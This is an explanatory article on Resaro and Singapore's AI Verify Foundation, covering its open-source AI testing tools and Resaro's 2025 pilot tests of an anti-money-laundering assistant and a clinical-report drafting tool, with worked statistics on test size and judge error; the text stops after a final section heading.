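# Resaro and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and testing ecosystem

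## Resaro, the AI Verify Foundation and its open-source testing tools

Resaro is a private company that tests AI systems other organisations have built or plan to use. It has headquarters in Singapore and Munich and is a premier member of the AI Verify Foundation, a not-for-profit. According to its *About the Foundation* page, the Foundation is a wholly owned subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that regulates and promotes the country's telecommunications, media and digital industries. The Foundation publishes free testing software and ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot of 2025, in which Resaro tested two applications. In October 2026, the Foundation accredited Resaro as one of its first five testing firms.

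AI assurance means gathering and reporting evidence that an AI system works as intended and within agreed risk limits. A company can do this for its own products. In third-party testing, an organisation that neither built nor deployed the system tests it. This removes the most obvious motive for a flattering result, though a client may still be paying the tester.

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is only one part of a finished application. The application also includes the written instructions that steer the model, the documents it draws on and the filters that block unwanted answers. Testing the model alone can miss faults in these other parts. A hospital's question-answering tool could run on a model with excellent exam scores and still give patients the wrong visiting hours because its search step fetched last year's leaflet. Testing the model alone can also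 turn up harmful answers that the application's filter might block. IMDA's Starter Kit, a set of voluntary guidelines for testing applications built on language models, warns that assurance claims lack credibility without well-designed tests.

### The Foundation and its members

Singapore's minister for communications and information, Josephine Teo, announced the Foundation on 7 June 2023. It was meant to draw on open-source developers around the world to build AI testing tools, and to raise testing capability for companies and regulators, according to the press release in AAP's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation* (2023). IMDA had already released an early version of its AI Verify toolkit for trial in May 2022, and it opened the code to the public in June 2023.

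Seven premier members were to guide the Foundation's strategy: IMDA, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, an AI company owned by the Singapore state investor Temasek. The law firm Rajah & Tann, in *Ensuring the Responsible Use of AI* (2023), also counted more than 60 general members. A year later, according to a press release that AAP carried, the total had passed 120, and Amazon Web Services and Dell had become premier members.

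Under the AI Verify Foundation's membership charter, each premier member appoints one representative to a Governing Committee, which advises on strategy and sets the direction of the product roadmap. The committee aims for consensus. When it votes, each representative has one vote, two-thirds of the representatives form a quorum, and a majority decides. The Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* currently lists nine premier members: Amazon Web Services, Dell, Google, IBM, IMDA, Microsoft, Red Hat, Resaro and Salesforce. Six representatives therefore form a quorum, and four of those six can carry a decision.

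Resaro has this influence by contract, not ownership. Under a footnote to the charter, premier and general members have none of the rights that company law gives members of a company limited by guarantee. IMDA owns the Foundation and is also a premier member. The committee's proceedings are confidential unless it chooses otherwise, so outsiders cannot tell what Resaro has argued for or how it has voted.

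General members are not entitled to a committee seat, although the chair can appoint further representatives without a vote. The AI Verify Foundation's *What Our General Members Say* includes statements from insurers, banks' suppliers, consultancies, a public research agency, and firms in the same business as Resaro, such as Advai, Armilla and BABL AI. Resaro is the only premier member whose main business is testing other people's AI, and it has a vote on the roadmap for tools that its competitors can also use.

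### Resaro's origins and its claim to be a founding member

Resaro was founded in 2023 and has between 11 and 50 staff, according to *Resaro*, its entry in the company directory FounderNest. Liu Feng-Yuan is a co-founder, according to *Ex-Temasek Execs Join AI Safety Startup Resaro.ai* in the newsletter Techzi. Liu had earlier started BasisAI, an AI company that Aicadium then bought. April Chin is now co-chief executive and head of the Singapore office. Chin spent over a decade in Singapore's Administrative Service, the senior tier of its civil service, and began working on responsible AI at BasisAI in 2019, according to *Speaker*, a biography on the Singapore International Cyber Week site.

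Resaro opened its Munich office in 2025. *Resaro Levels Up* (Resaro, 2025) introduced Olly Salzmann, a former partner at Deloitte Germany, as chief executive there and Sebastian Hallensleben as chief trust officer. Hallensleben chairs the joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC that is drafting Europe's AI standards, so Resaro has people close to rule-making on two continents.

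Resaro's *Our Story* describes the company as an independent provider that tests "mission-critical" systems. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* divides Resaro's services into technical evaluation, stress-testing, advice and training. The company's work is not limited to language models. An IMDA directory entry refers to "dual-use" systems, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. It also describes Clarity, a Resaro product that generates fake video, audio, images and text so that customers can measure how well their deepfake detectors work. The articles listed beside Resaro's *AI Assurance Forum Report* also cover facial recognition and drone detection.

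In an undated announcement of its partnership with the Foundation, Resaro calls itself "a founding and premier member". It is a premier member, but its claim to be a founding one does not fit the launch records. IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say*, an annex to the launch announcement, has statements from the six companies then in the premier tier, and Resaro is not one of them. Aicadium is, and Liu Feng-Yuan signed its statement as vice president for business development.

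An older copy of the AI Verify Foundation's questions page lists Aicadium among the premier members, but the current page lists Resaro instead. Aicadium's launch statement now appears with those of the general members, almost word for word, except that "a premier member" has become "a member". Aicadium evidently moved down a tier, and Resaro joined the premier tier with a co-founder who had spoken for Aicadium at the launch. Resaro may be counting the co-founder's history as its own. It may also have been one of the 60 or more general members in June 2023 and moved up later, which would make "founding and premier" loosely accurate. Neither Resaro nor the Foundation explains the phrase in these documents, and Techzi called the company's ties to Aicadium and Temasek "unclear".

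The date of Resaro's entry is uncertain too. Its announcement describes the May 2024 release of one of the Foundation's tools as a past event, so Resaro was a premier member at some point after that month. The first-anniversary release listed only Amazon Web Services and Dell as new premier members. In a later statement to TechNode Global about a partnership with the Singapore technology firm Temus, Chin said "premier member" without "founding".

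### How the AI Verify toolkit works

The Foundation maintains two main pieces of software, each for a different generation of AI. The AI Verify toolkit is for conventional machine-learning models, which sort cases into classes, such as loans to approve or reject, or predict a number, such as the sale price of a flat. It is based on a testing framework of 11 principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and a last one that covers inclusive growth and the well-being of society and the environment.

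A company begins with process checks, filling in a checklist for each principle. The 11 checklists contain 85 testable criteria in total, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*. The software tracks what is left to complete and summarises how far the system aligns with the framework.

The technical tests come next and cover only fairness, explainability and robustness. The user supplies the trained model as a file, or a connection to it, and a dataset of table rows or images. The toolkit feeds data into the model and studies the output without examining the model's inner workings.

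The fairness tests compare error rates between groups of people. Suppose a model screens loan applicants. Its false negative rate for a group is FN / (FN + TP), where FN is the number of creditworthy applicants it turned down and TP the number it accepted. A rate of 10 per cent for men and 25 per cent for women would be a gap of 15 points. The toolkit offers eight such measures, and the choice between them matters, because a model usually cannot satisfy them all. Positive predictive value, the share of accepted applicants who really are creditworthy, works out as

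PPV = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

where p is the share of creditworthy people in the group, TPR the share of them whom the model accepts, and FPR the share of the others whom it accepts by mistake. If two groups differ in p, an imperfect model that treats them equally on TPR and FPR must treat them unequally on PPV. A report that a model "passed" a fairness test therefore means little until the reader knows which measure the tester picked.

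The toolkit has three explainability methods, all of which estimate how much each input feature affects the prediction. A partial dependence plot varies one feature, such as income, and averages the predictions over the values of all the others. Accumulated local effects add up the changes in prediction over many small intervals of the feature, which avoids testing the model on unlikely combinations of feature values. Shapley values, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a prize among players, divide a single prediction among the features.

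The robustness tests alter the data and measure how far accuracy falls. For tables, a "boundary attack" searches for small changes to a case that change the model's decision. For images, the AI Verify Foundation's *Image Corruption Toolbox* adds visual noise, blur, digital faults such as heavy compression, or weather such as fog and snow, each at five levels of severity. These tests would reveal, for example, a model that reads road signs well in sunshine but badly in light rain.

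In the last step, the toolkit produces a report from a ready-made or custom template, with test results and checklist answers side by side. Readers should distinguish between the two. The report can include measurements of fairness, explainability and robustness, but for the other eight principles, including accountability and data governance, the evidence is the company's own answers, unless an outside tester has checked them.

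The AI Verify Foundation's *Introduction* to version 2.0, the current generation, lists three changes: better support for image models, a simpler interface, and the addition of Veritas, a set of fairness and transparency tests for financial firms that reflects the Monetary Authority of Singapore's requirements. These changes do not extend testing to chatbots, whose answers are free text and seldom match a single correct label.

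### How Project Moonshot works

In May 2024, the Foundation released an open beta of Project Moonshot, a tool for testing language models and the applications built on them. It combines benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, with red-teaming, in which a tester tries to make the system misbehave.

The AI Verify Foundation's Moonshot documentation defines the parts of a benchmark run. A connector links the software to the system under test. A dataset holds pairs of inputs and targets, where the target is the answer taken as correct (the "ground truth"). A prompt template wraps each input in suitable wording. A metric scores the replies. One or more datasets and metrics make a "recipe", and recipes on a common theme make a "cookbook". Moonshot produces a readable report and a raw file with the evaluation of every answer.

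Many recipes convert the score into a letter grade. In an example from the AI Verify Foundation's *moonshot-data*, the software prompts a model to complete toxic sentences, and a classifier rates the completions. A score from 0 to 19 gets an A, and a score from 80 to 100 gets an E. The bands are set in a text file, and anyone who writes a recipe can choose different ones.

Moonshot has a cookbook for each of four risks in IMDA's Starter Kit. The AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists these tests:

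| Risk | Tests | Prompts | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (fabricated or unsupported output) | MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 17,487 | Multiple choice |
| | Facts About Singapore | 276 | True/false and multiple choice |
| Undesirable content | Twelve AILuminate tests, on crime, hate, self-harm, unqualified advice and similar topics | 900 in total | A language model as judge |
| | Singapore Safety Questions | 59 | Automatic safety classifier |
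| | Real Toxicity Prompts | 198,884 | Toxicity classifier |
| Data disclosure | AILuminate privacy test | 100 | A language model as judge |
| Adversarial prompts | CyberSecEval prompt injections | 251 | A language model as judge |

AILuminate comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium with which the Foundation develops safety benchmarks. A prompt injection is text that tries to override an application's instructions. The Foundation's questions page adds bias in decision-making to the Starter Kit's risks, and gives a sample of the local questions: whether nasi lemak is an Indian dish of coconut rice with braised chicken. (It is a Malay dish, and a model trained mostly on American text might not know.)

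Small tests give imprecise estimates of how often an application answers safely. If it answers 95 of 100 prompts safely, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 89 to 98 per cent, assuming the prompts resemble what users will type. The tests of financial, medical, legal and electoral advice have only 25 prompts each, so 24 safe answers on one of them would give an interval from about 80 to 99 per cent. The Starter Kit therefore recommends that testers report confidence intervals and read the failures. When a language model judges the answers, its mistakes add error that the interval does not capture.

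In a red-teaming session, the tester connects one or more applications, sends them the same hostile prompt and compares the replies. Writing such prompts by hand is slow, so Moonshot has "attack modules" that generate them automatically. It also has "context strategies" that carry earlier conversation into each new prompt.

*Moonshot* has two versions. The AI Verify Foundation's original (2023) has a web interface, and its read-me file still listed version 0.7.6 as a beta in early 2026. IMDA has since announced a general-availability version, which developers can build into their release process so that the safety tests run again whenever the model or the application changes. Its first tests suit question-and-answer applications. A companion program applies the process checks to generative AI, using the same 11 principles.

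Moonshot can test a whole application as well as a model, since a connector can point at either, but its ready-made questions are general. A high MMLU score is little evidence of whether a clinic's booking assistant offers real appointments. To test that, the tester has to write a custom dataset with the clinic's own questions and correct answers, and perhaps a custom metric. Moonshot accepts both. In its announcement, Resaro singles out this modular design, which lets third-party testers add benchmarks and metrics for a particular use.

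### What Resaro contributed to the tools

Resaro says it contributed new testing algorithms to version 2.0 of the AI Verify toolkit, simplified the installation and improved the user experience. It also describes itself as a design partner for Moonshot that carried out alpha testing (testing before wider release) and pushed development towards what industry needs. The same announcement quotes Shameek Kundu, the Foundation's executive director, who credits Resaro with "an important role in advancing open-source AI testing frameworks" but does not mention a particular algorithm or release.

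The changes in version 2.0 match the description. The interface and image corruption toolbox are new. Users can now install each test separately with one command, as the package page for AI Verify's *aiverify-digital-corruptions* explains. The dates are also plausible, since piwheels' *aiverify-digital-corruptions* (2024) lists a pre-release of that package in November 2024 and version 2.0.0 in April 2025. This evidence confirms that the work was done, but not who did it. The package page lists the developer as "AI Verify", and the Foundation's account of what is new in version 2.0 credits no outside company.

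Resaro's account is harder to reconcile with the public record on Moonshot. The Foundation thanks seven design partners and contributors for the May 2024 launch: Thomson Medical, GovTech Singapore, DataRobot, Singtel, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Damo Academy and MLCommons. Resaro is not on that list or credited in Moonshot's read-me files. It may have tested a later version, or its testing may have been too informal for a public acknowledgement.

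Missing credits are weak evidence against the claim. The Foundation's charter requires a sign-off with every code contribution, but such a sign-off identifies the person who submits the code and need not name an employer. Alpha testing and design advice often leave no trace in code. The evidence for Resaro's contributions is its own announcement and Kundu's endorsement in it. The endorsement carries some weight because Kundu runs the organisation that received the help. Neither source identifies a specific test in either toolkit that Resaro wrote.

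## The 2025 pilot and Resaro's test of an anti-money-laundering assistant

In the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which ran from February to May 2025, specialist firms tested AI applications that companies and public bodies were already using or planned to launch. Josephine Teo, by then Singapore's minister for digital development and information, announced the pilot in Paris on 10 February (*Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*, MDDI, 2025). The AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* scheduled the tests for March and April. The Foundation and IMDA published their findings on 29 May.

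### The pilot's design

The pilot paired 17 deployers, the organisations whose applications were tested, with 16 testing firms. About half of these 33 organisations were in Singapore and the rest were in eight other jurisdictions, according to the AI Verify Foundation's main report. Some deployers and testers found each other, and the Foundation matched the others. Most deployers used the application themselves, but five, including Resaro's partner Tookitaki, built theirs for client companies. Nine applications were in full production, seven were in beta or open to selected users, and one was still in testing.

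The pilot had five ground rules:

- The application had to use at least one large language model or multimodal model (one that also handles images, audio or video).
- It had to be live or intended to go live, which ruled out proofs of concept.
- The exercise had to consist of technical tests, not reviews of a company's procedures.
- The tests had to cover the application, not just the model underneath.
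- The tester had to be a third party.

IMDA and the Foundation hoped the pilot would identify common testing practices that could feed into future standards. They also wanted it to lay the groundwork for an AI assurance market, possibly with an accreditation scheme, and to produce ideas for developing testing software, including the Foundation's own Project Moonshot.

They sought no access to the test results. The pilot was a study of how firms choose risks, then design and run tests. Its findings cannot show whether any of the 17 products was good enough to use. Keeping the results private probably made it easier to find participants, since a bank or hospital has less to fear from an outside tester if a government agency will not see the faults. It also meant that nobody outside each pair could check claims about a product's performance.

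### What the pilot found about test data and effort

Each deployer began by naming the risks that mattered most to it. Deployers named inaccurate or incomplete output most often, in 15 use cases, and unsafe content and breaches of use-specific rules in nine each. IMDA's *Singapore Unveils Insights from World's First Technical Testing of Real World Applications* (2025) lists as a key finding that risk depends on context. For example, an invented detail might be dangerous in a clinic but only a nuisance on a staff helpdesk.

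Testers therefore made little use of ready-made benchmarks, except to check public-facing applications for unsafe content. They needed questions and correct answers specific to each application, but in 13 of the 17 use cases, participants had trouble finding or generating relevant test data. The next most common problems were slow or limited access to the application and restrictions for confidentiality, privacy or security, which each affected five use cases. Data from live use was unavailable during the pilot, and older records often needed new labels from an expert before testers could use them.

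Most testers used a few hundred test cases, because they had spent much of the time deciding what to test and how. Two firms, PRISM Eval and Verify AI, ran tens or hundreds of thousands. Many pairs needed 50 to 100 hours of work in total, over two to four weeks.

Two other tests took very different amounts of time. Changi General Hospital, a public hospital in Singapore, had an application that summarises colonoscopy and tissue reports and recommends follow-up. The consulting firm SoftServe tested it on about 100 anonymised reports, and the two teams spent about 30 hours in total, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025). They concluded that 100 reports were too few to capture the variety of real ones. The accounting firm PwC spent about 520 hours testing a tool that drafts emails to Standard Chartered's wealth-management clients, and the bank spent about 100 hours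 more. The AI Verify Foundation's *StanChart X PwC Solutions* (2025) adds that risk reviews and contracts took considerable time before testing began.

The hospital test also showed why testers should look at more than the final answer. SoftServe checked the facts that the application had extracted from each report separately from its recommendation. Sometimes the recommendation was right although an extracted fact was wrong, because several criteria can lead to the same advice. A test of the recommendation alone would have counted those cases as successes. Resaro also worked at the level of single facts when it tested FinMate, one of its two applications in the pilot. (The other belonged to the drug company MSD, and the pilot's main report lists its purpose only as "confidential".)

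### What FinMate does and which risks Resaro tested

Banks and other financial institutions have to watch for money laundering. Their software raises an alert when a customer or transaction looks suspicious. An investigator reads the file, decides what to do and records the reasons, which the institution's compliance staff and regulators may later inspect. Tookitaki sells software for this work, which includes an assistant called FinMate.

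FinMate has two modules, according to *FinMate*, the AI Verify Foundation's case study of the test. Smart Narration automatically gathers the data behind an alert into a written account of the case. FinMate Copilot is a chatbot for investigators. When an investigator asks a question, it selects an analytical tool, runs it on the institution's internal data and writes an answer from the result. The chatbot can go wrong in more places than Smart Narration, since it might pick the wrong tool or misreport its result.

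Tookitaki expected trusted employees to use FinMate inside their company's systems. It gave priority to two risks, inaccuracy and misuse. An inaccurate narrative could lead an investigator to close a case that deserved a report to the authorities, or to pursue an innocent customer. Misuse meant requests that break the institution's rules, such as attempts to get into a forbidden database, see another customer's personal details or get tips on closing alerts automatically. FinMate was supposed to refuse such requests.

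### How Resaro measured accuracy

Resaro had no real client data, so it used a semi-automated process to create synthetic alerts that resembled high-risk cases. The facts in each alert served as the ground truth for marking the narrative.

Resaro then ran the alerts through FinMate in batches. A language model extracted the key facts from each narrative, including amounts, dates, names (with the real ones masked) and critical instructions. Resaro's own code matched these facts to the ground truth in two ways. Fixed rules checked values such as amounts. For wording, the code used TF-IDF, a method that turns a text into a list of numbers, one for each word, with higher numbers for words that are frequent in that text but rare in others. It then compared two such lists, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity:

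similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 when the texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they have no words in common. Changing the word order does not affect the score, but the score can stay high even when the meaning changes. For example, "The customer is on the sanctions list" and "the customer is not on the sanctions list" get a high score. So do two sentences that differ only in the amount of a transfer, which is why the separate check on values matters.

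Most testers in the pilot asked a language model to judge the answers. For FinMate, Resaro used a model only to extract the facts, then compared them using rules and word statistics, which give the same result each time. Extraction errors can still distort the score. FinMate scores too low if the model misses a fact in the narrative, and too high if the model corrects a wrong date. The case study gives no error rate for this step, but it describes extraction as a key challenge because FinMate's answers had no consistent structure and Resaro had to write custom scripts to read them.

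The main measures were precision and recall. Precision is the share of the stated facts that are correct, and recall is the share of the facts in the alert that the narrative states correctly:

precision = correct facts stated / all facts stated

recall = correct facts stated / all facts in the alert

In an invented example, an alert holds 10 facts and the narrative states nine, getting eight right and one, the date of a transfer, wrong. Precision is 8/9, or 89 per cent, and recall is 8/10, or 80 per cent. A tester needs both figures because a narrative consisting of a single correct fact would have perfect precision but 10 per cent recall, and an investigator who relied on it would miss most of the case.

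In their basic form, both measures treat all facts as equally important, so a misspelt street name counts as much as a missing match on a sanctions list. The pilot's main report warns about the same problem in the hospital test, where a wrong number of polyps could make an otherwise good summary useless. The FinMate case study does not mention weighting facts.

It also lists "faithfulness" as a measure but doesn't define it. The main report points out that testers use this word to mean either that the source supports every statement or only that the source contradicts none. The difference matters considerably in a document that a regulator may read. For example, if a narrative said that a customer had no earlier alerts and the file contained nothing on the matter, the statement would fail the stricter test but pass the looser one.

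### The test cases and what they cost

Resaro used 400 alerts to test the narratives and 300 queries to test the chatbot:

| Module | Test cases | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Narration | 200 | English, with a spread of alerts involving up to two people, three or four, and five or more |
| | 100 | Mandarin |
| | 100 | Deliberately corrupted data |
| FinMate Copilot | 300 | Investigators' questions covering all the chatbot's tools, and attempts at misuse |

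The corrupted alerts imitated errors in real records. Some had misspelt names, dates in the wrong format or nonsense in fields that should have been empty. Others had negative ages, nonexistent categories or fields that contradicted each other. A narrative could repeat a negative age, leave it out or include a warning for the investigator, and the case study does not explain which of these counted as correct.

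For the misuse tests, Resaro manually collected requests that violate standard anti-money-laundering policies, generated random variations of them and automatically checked whether the chatbot refused. The case study does not report how many of the 300 queries were misuse attempts. It includes the instructions for generating queries, which specify typing errors, colloquial language and ambiguous situations but also require every query to be "clear, specific, and unambiguous". Tired investigators are unlikely to write that way, so the queries may have been easier than real ones.

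Resaro spent about 120 hours on the test and Tookitaki about 30, mainly on preparing the test environment, data and documents. Computing cost 10 Singapore dollars for generating the data, about 180 for producing FinMate's narratives and answers, and 100 for evaluating them. Hewlett Packard Enterprise provided most of the language-model service free. At market prices, about 10 million tokens (word fragments) in each direction would have added about $6. At this scale, skilled labour was the main expense. A larger set of synthetic cases would have cost little more in computing, but someone would still have had to make sure that the extra cases were realistic.

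### What 700 test cases could establish

Even a perfect result would have left some room for failure. If an application fails at a rate *p*, and the test cases are independent and representative of real use, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance at 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that a clean result still allows at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

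This is about 3 per cent for 100 cases, such as the Mandarin alerts, about 1 per cent for 300 cases, and about 0.75 per cent for all 400 narratives. A 1 per cent failure rate would mean 100 bad answers in every 10,000. A large bank might tolerate that in draft narratives that an investigator checks, but not when the assistant is asked for other customers' data.

The upper limit on the failure rate is higher for smaller groups of queries. If 50 of the 300 queries were attempts at misuse, a clean record on those 50 would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 6 per cent. Variations of the same request are also not independent, so a hundred rewordings of 10 forbidden requests give good evidence about those 10 but much less about requests that nobody thought to test. And if the synthetic alerts were tidier than a bank's real ones, the calculation would not apply to the real ones, however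 many cases Resaro ran.

In a guest article in the pilot's main report, Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, wrote that about 10,000 prompts are enough to catch a failure rate of 0.01 per cent with 99.99 per cent confidence. By the formula above, 10,000 prompts would have only a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one failure, and reaching 99.99 per cent would take about 92,000. The corrected number strengthens his broader argument that brute force is impractical and testers should search for likely failures.

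### Claims of "airtight" controls and "no hallucinations"

The case study publishes no scores. It omits precision and recall for English, Mandarin and corrupted data, as well as the number of forbidden requests the chatbot refused. FinMate ran on synthetic data in Tookitaki's internal quality-assurance environment, where no bank investigators were using it for real cases.

Resaro is much more confident in *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant*, where it writes that its work helped to "confirm governance controls were airtight". No test of this size could confirm that. Even a clean record on all 300 queries, which Resaro does not claim, would be compatible with a failure rate of one in a hundred. The published material supports at most the conclusion that Resaro tried a range of forbidden requests and was satisfied with the outcome.

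Tookitaki went further in an undated article about AI Verify, describing itself as the first in its field to achieve "independent validation" under Singapore's AI Verify programme. The article cites more than 400 "real-world" scenarios and uses the heading "No Hallucinations". The number and the two languages match Resaro's test, but the alerts in that test were synthetic. The pilot did not validate products either, since its organisers never asked for the results. Resaro wrote that its scrutiny "helped catch" hallucinations, which suggests but does not prove that FinMate produced some.

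Tookitaki is more careful in a later article in the same series, *Eliminating AI Hallucinations in Financial Crime Detection*, where it concedes that no AI system can be infallible and says its goal is to make hallucinations "statistically negligible". The article gives no hallucination rate, so a bank cannot tell how close FinMate is to that goal.

SoftServe and PwC also kept their results confidential, so the missing scores are not a sign that FinMate did badly. But SoftServe and the hospital did publish some findings about the application, including that it seemed to extract facts much less accurately when it had to find them all at once. The FinMate case study describes no particular error, but it recommends that FinMate's instructions be explicit about edge cases and anomalies in the data, which may mean that the assistant handled the corrupted alerts unevenly.

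Before the tests, April Chin said that Resaro would give deployers "critical technical evidence" on the performance, safety and security of their applications, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Resaro joins Global AI Assurance Pilot by AI Verify Foundation in Singapore* (2025). Tookitaki presumably received that evidence and could act on it. A bank deciding whether to buy FinMate would have to ask Tookitaki for the full report.

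### Practical lessons from the test

The published material is more useful as a guide to testing. It advises developers to plan for outside testers when they design a system, by having the software log each step so that a tester can trace a wrong answer to its source, and by keeping the documentation in one place. The 30 hours of preparation at Tookitaki show roughly how much a tester needs from the developer, even in a small exercise. Resaro also had to understand how the database linked its records before it could invent realistic alerts, so a tester who sees only the chat window would struggle to repeat this work.

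Resaro draws three further lessons. Before measuring quality, a tester has to establish who will use the application, for what task, and what standard it must meet. The amount of testing should be proportionate to the risk. The same language model could pass hallucination tests in one system and fail them in another, depending on the structure of the prompt and the subject matter. Resaro gives no figures for this last finding, but it is the best argument in the article for testing whole applications.

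Abhishek Chatterjee, Tookitaki's founder and chief executive, credits Resaro's work with "significantly improving our testing practices" and making the product more resilient. Tookitaki was Resaro's client, the praise appears in Resaro's own article, and Chatterjee does not name a fault that Tookitaki fixed. His statement is still the only public evidence that the test changed anything at Tookitaki. The claim about testing practices is easier to believe than the one about resilience, because the company came out of the pilot with a method and test cases that it could rerun on the next version of FinMate.

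## Resaro's test of a tool that drafts clinical study reports

The other application Resaro tested in the pilot was iRAP, which drafts clinical study reports for MSD, the drug company known as Merck & Co. in the United States and Canada. A clinical study report sets out how a company ran a trial and what it found. Regulators rely on these reports when deciding whether to approve a medicine, so a wrong number can have serious effects on people outside the company.

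### What iRAP does and which risks Resaro tested

iRAP combines fixed rules with a language model. A medical writer selects the trial's protocol, which is the plan the researchers had to follow, and its tables, listings and figures, which hold the results. The rules extract the relevant data, and the model writes text from them, guided by MSD's own library of prompts. According to the AI Verify Foundation's case study, the output is a draft in 14 sections, including a synopsis, the study's objectives, efficacy, safety and conclusions. Writers then edit the draft before MSD submits it.

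MSD (2025) announced a platform for the same job in a press release four weeks after the pilot's findings came out. The release does not mention iRAP or the pilot, but the descriptions are similar enough that the platform is probably iRAP or a system built around it. MSD reported that the average time for a first draft, including full human review, had fallen from 180 hours to 80, and that the number of errors had halved. It did not give the starting number of errors, so the number remaining is unknown. MSD had already submitted the first reports produced on the platform.

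Resaro tested only for inaccurate or incomplete output, which could undermine writers' trust in iRAP, delay a report and add to the cost of manual checking. It did not test for security threats such as prompt injection, so the results could not show whether an instruction hidden in an input document would change a draft. The case study calls these threats "critical" but gives no reason for leaving them out. It describes bias and offensive language as moderate concerns in one passage and as unlikely in another. A report built from trial tables and edited by specialists is unlikely to contain offensive language, so factual error was a sensible priority for a short exercise.

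### How Resaro looked for hallucinations

The case study defines a hallucination as content that "introduces unsupported or fabricated details" or "misrepresents or omits critical protocol or TLF [tables, listings and figures] information". Its examples include insights that the results do not support, values ranked in the wrong order and references to tables that do not exist. Under this definition, a draft that leaves out a serious side effect contains a hallucination even if every sentence in it is true.

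Resaro tested a single report, generated from one publicly available clinical trial. Its staff manually extracted the source information and paired it with the text that the model had written. They also extracted the instructions for each section from the prompt library. A language model acting as a judge then compared each passage with its source and its instructions. The case study gives GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2024, as an example of the judge. The tests used three metrics:

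- Faithfulness measures how factually consistent a passage is with the source. Testers often calculate it as the share of a passage's claims that the source supports, but the case study gives no formula and notes that different prompts produce different versions of the metric.
- Contradiction looks only for claims that conflict with the source and ignores whether the source supports the rest.
- Prompt alignment measures whether the passage follows the instructions in its prompt.

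Suppose a results table shows that 12 of 200 participants had headaches but doesn't give their severity, and the draft reads, "Twelve participants had headaches, all of them mild." The claim that the headaches were mild should fail a strict faithfulness check but pass the contradiction check. If the prompt had required numbers without interpretation, the sentence would also fail on prompt alignment.

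Unsupported claims of this kind are common in the field. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had three language models summarise 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and payers. Unsupported claims were the main type of failure for all three. A contradiction score alone would therefore be a poor way to judge a tool like iRAP.

In the last step, people reviewed the passages the judge had flagged. They checked whether each fact could be traced to the source, whether the passage departed from its instructions, and whether it could mislead readers or violate reporting standards. The case study's summary page calls this "review by human experts", but according to the detailed account, the testers did it, using the prompt library for context and working without a full-time subject specialist. Such reviewers can spot a wrong number but are less well placed to judge whether "well tolerated"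 is a fair description of a drug's side effects.

### The source that Resaro rebuilt from the report

The case study is inconsistent about where the source information came from. The summary page describes running a prepared dataset through iRAP, and the section on test design describes extracting data from the original protocol and tables. But according to the section on data, Resaro had no direct access to those originals and reconstructed them from the finished report. The lessons at the end confirm that the team could not use the originals as planned because of the system's architecture and MSD's rules on data.

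This creates a problem that the case study does not discuss and that is inferred here from the published method. If 14 participants left the trial because of side effects and iRAP's draft gave the number as 12 in both its table and its text, the rebuilt source would also contain 12, and the judge would find a perfect match. If the draft left out a result, the rebuilt source would lack it too. The test could catch a paragraph that disagreed with a table elsewhere in the same report, but it could miss errors that were consistent throughout the report.

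How much this matters depends on how iRAP fills its tables. If its rules copy the trial data directly into them, the tables are probably accurate and a reasonable standard for judging the model's paragraphs. In that case the test was a fair check on the model but not on the rules. Since the trial was public, Resaro might also have compared the draft with published results, but the case study does not mention this.

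### Errors that the judge did not flag

The human review has a similar gap, also inferred from the method. Suppose a draft has 200 passages and 20 of them are wrong. The judge flags 15, and reviewers find nine real errors and six false alarms, so they know that 60 per cent of the flags were right. The other 11 errors are among the 185 passages that nobody reread, and the review's results would be the same whether those passages contained 50 errors or none.

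*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) reports this problem and measures both kinds of mistake. One model answered 160 cardiology questions, and a smaller one, GPT-4.1-mini, checked each claim against European guidelines. A manual audit of all 606 flags found that only 284, just under half, were true hallucinations. A doctor then reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts and found five errors. After weighting the sample, the estimated share of accepted claims that were wrong was 3.2 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 0.7 to 6.7 per cent).

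That rate is low, but the system had accepted 14,274 claims, so the estimate implies about 450 undetected errors, possibly more than the system caught. The judge was also inconsistent between runs. A single run found only 36 to 41 per cent of the hallucinations that the audit confirmed, while three runs together found 71 to 80 per cent. The iRAP case study does not mention repeated runs.

A judge's mistakes also distort the overall score, and in a predictable way. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, express the share of passages that a judge accepts, on average, as

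p = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

where θ is the share that are really correct, q₁ the share of correct passages that the judge accepts, and q₀ the share of wrong passages that it rejects. Take a judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7. A tool that is right 95 per cent of the time would score 87 per cent, and one that is right 60 per cent of the time would score 66 per cent. The judge makes the good tool look worse and the bad one look better. A tester who knows both rates can recover the true figure:

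θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Measuring the rates requires a sample of correct and incorrect passages that people have marked independently of the judge, and flagged passages alone don't provide one. Unless MSD's restrictions prevented it, Resaro could have had someone mark a random selection of accepted passages, or planted known errors in the draft and counted how many the judge caught.

### Why omissions are especially hard to catch

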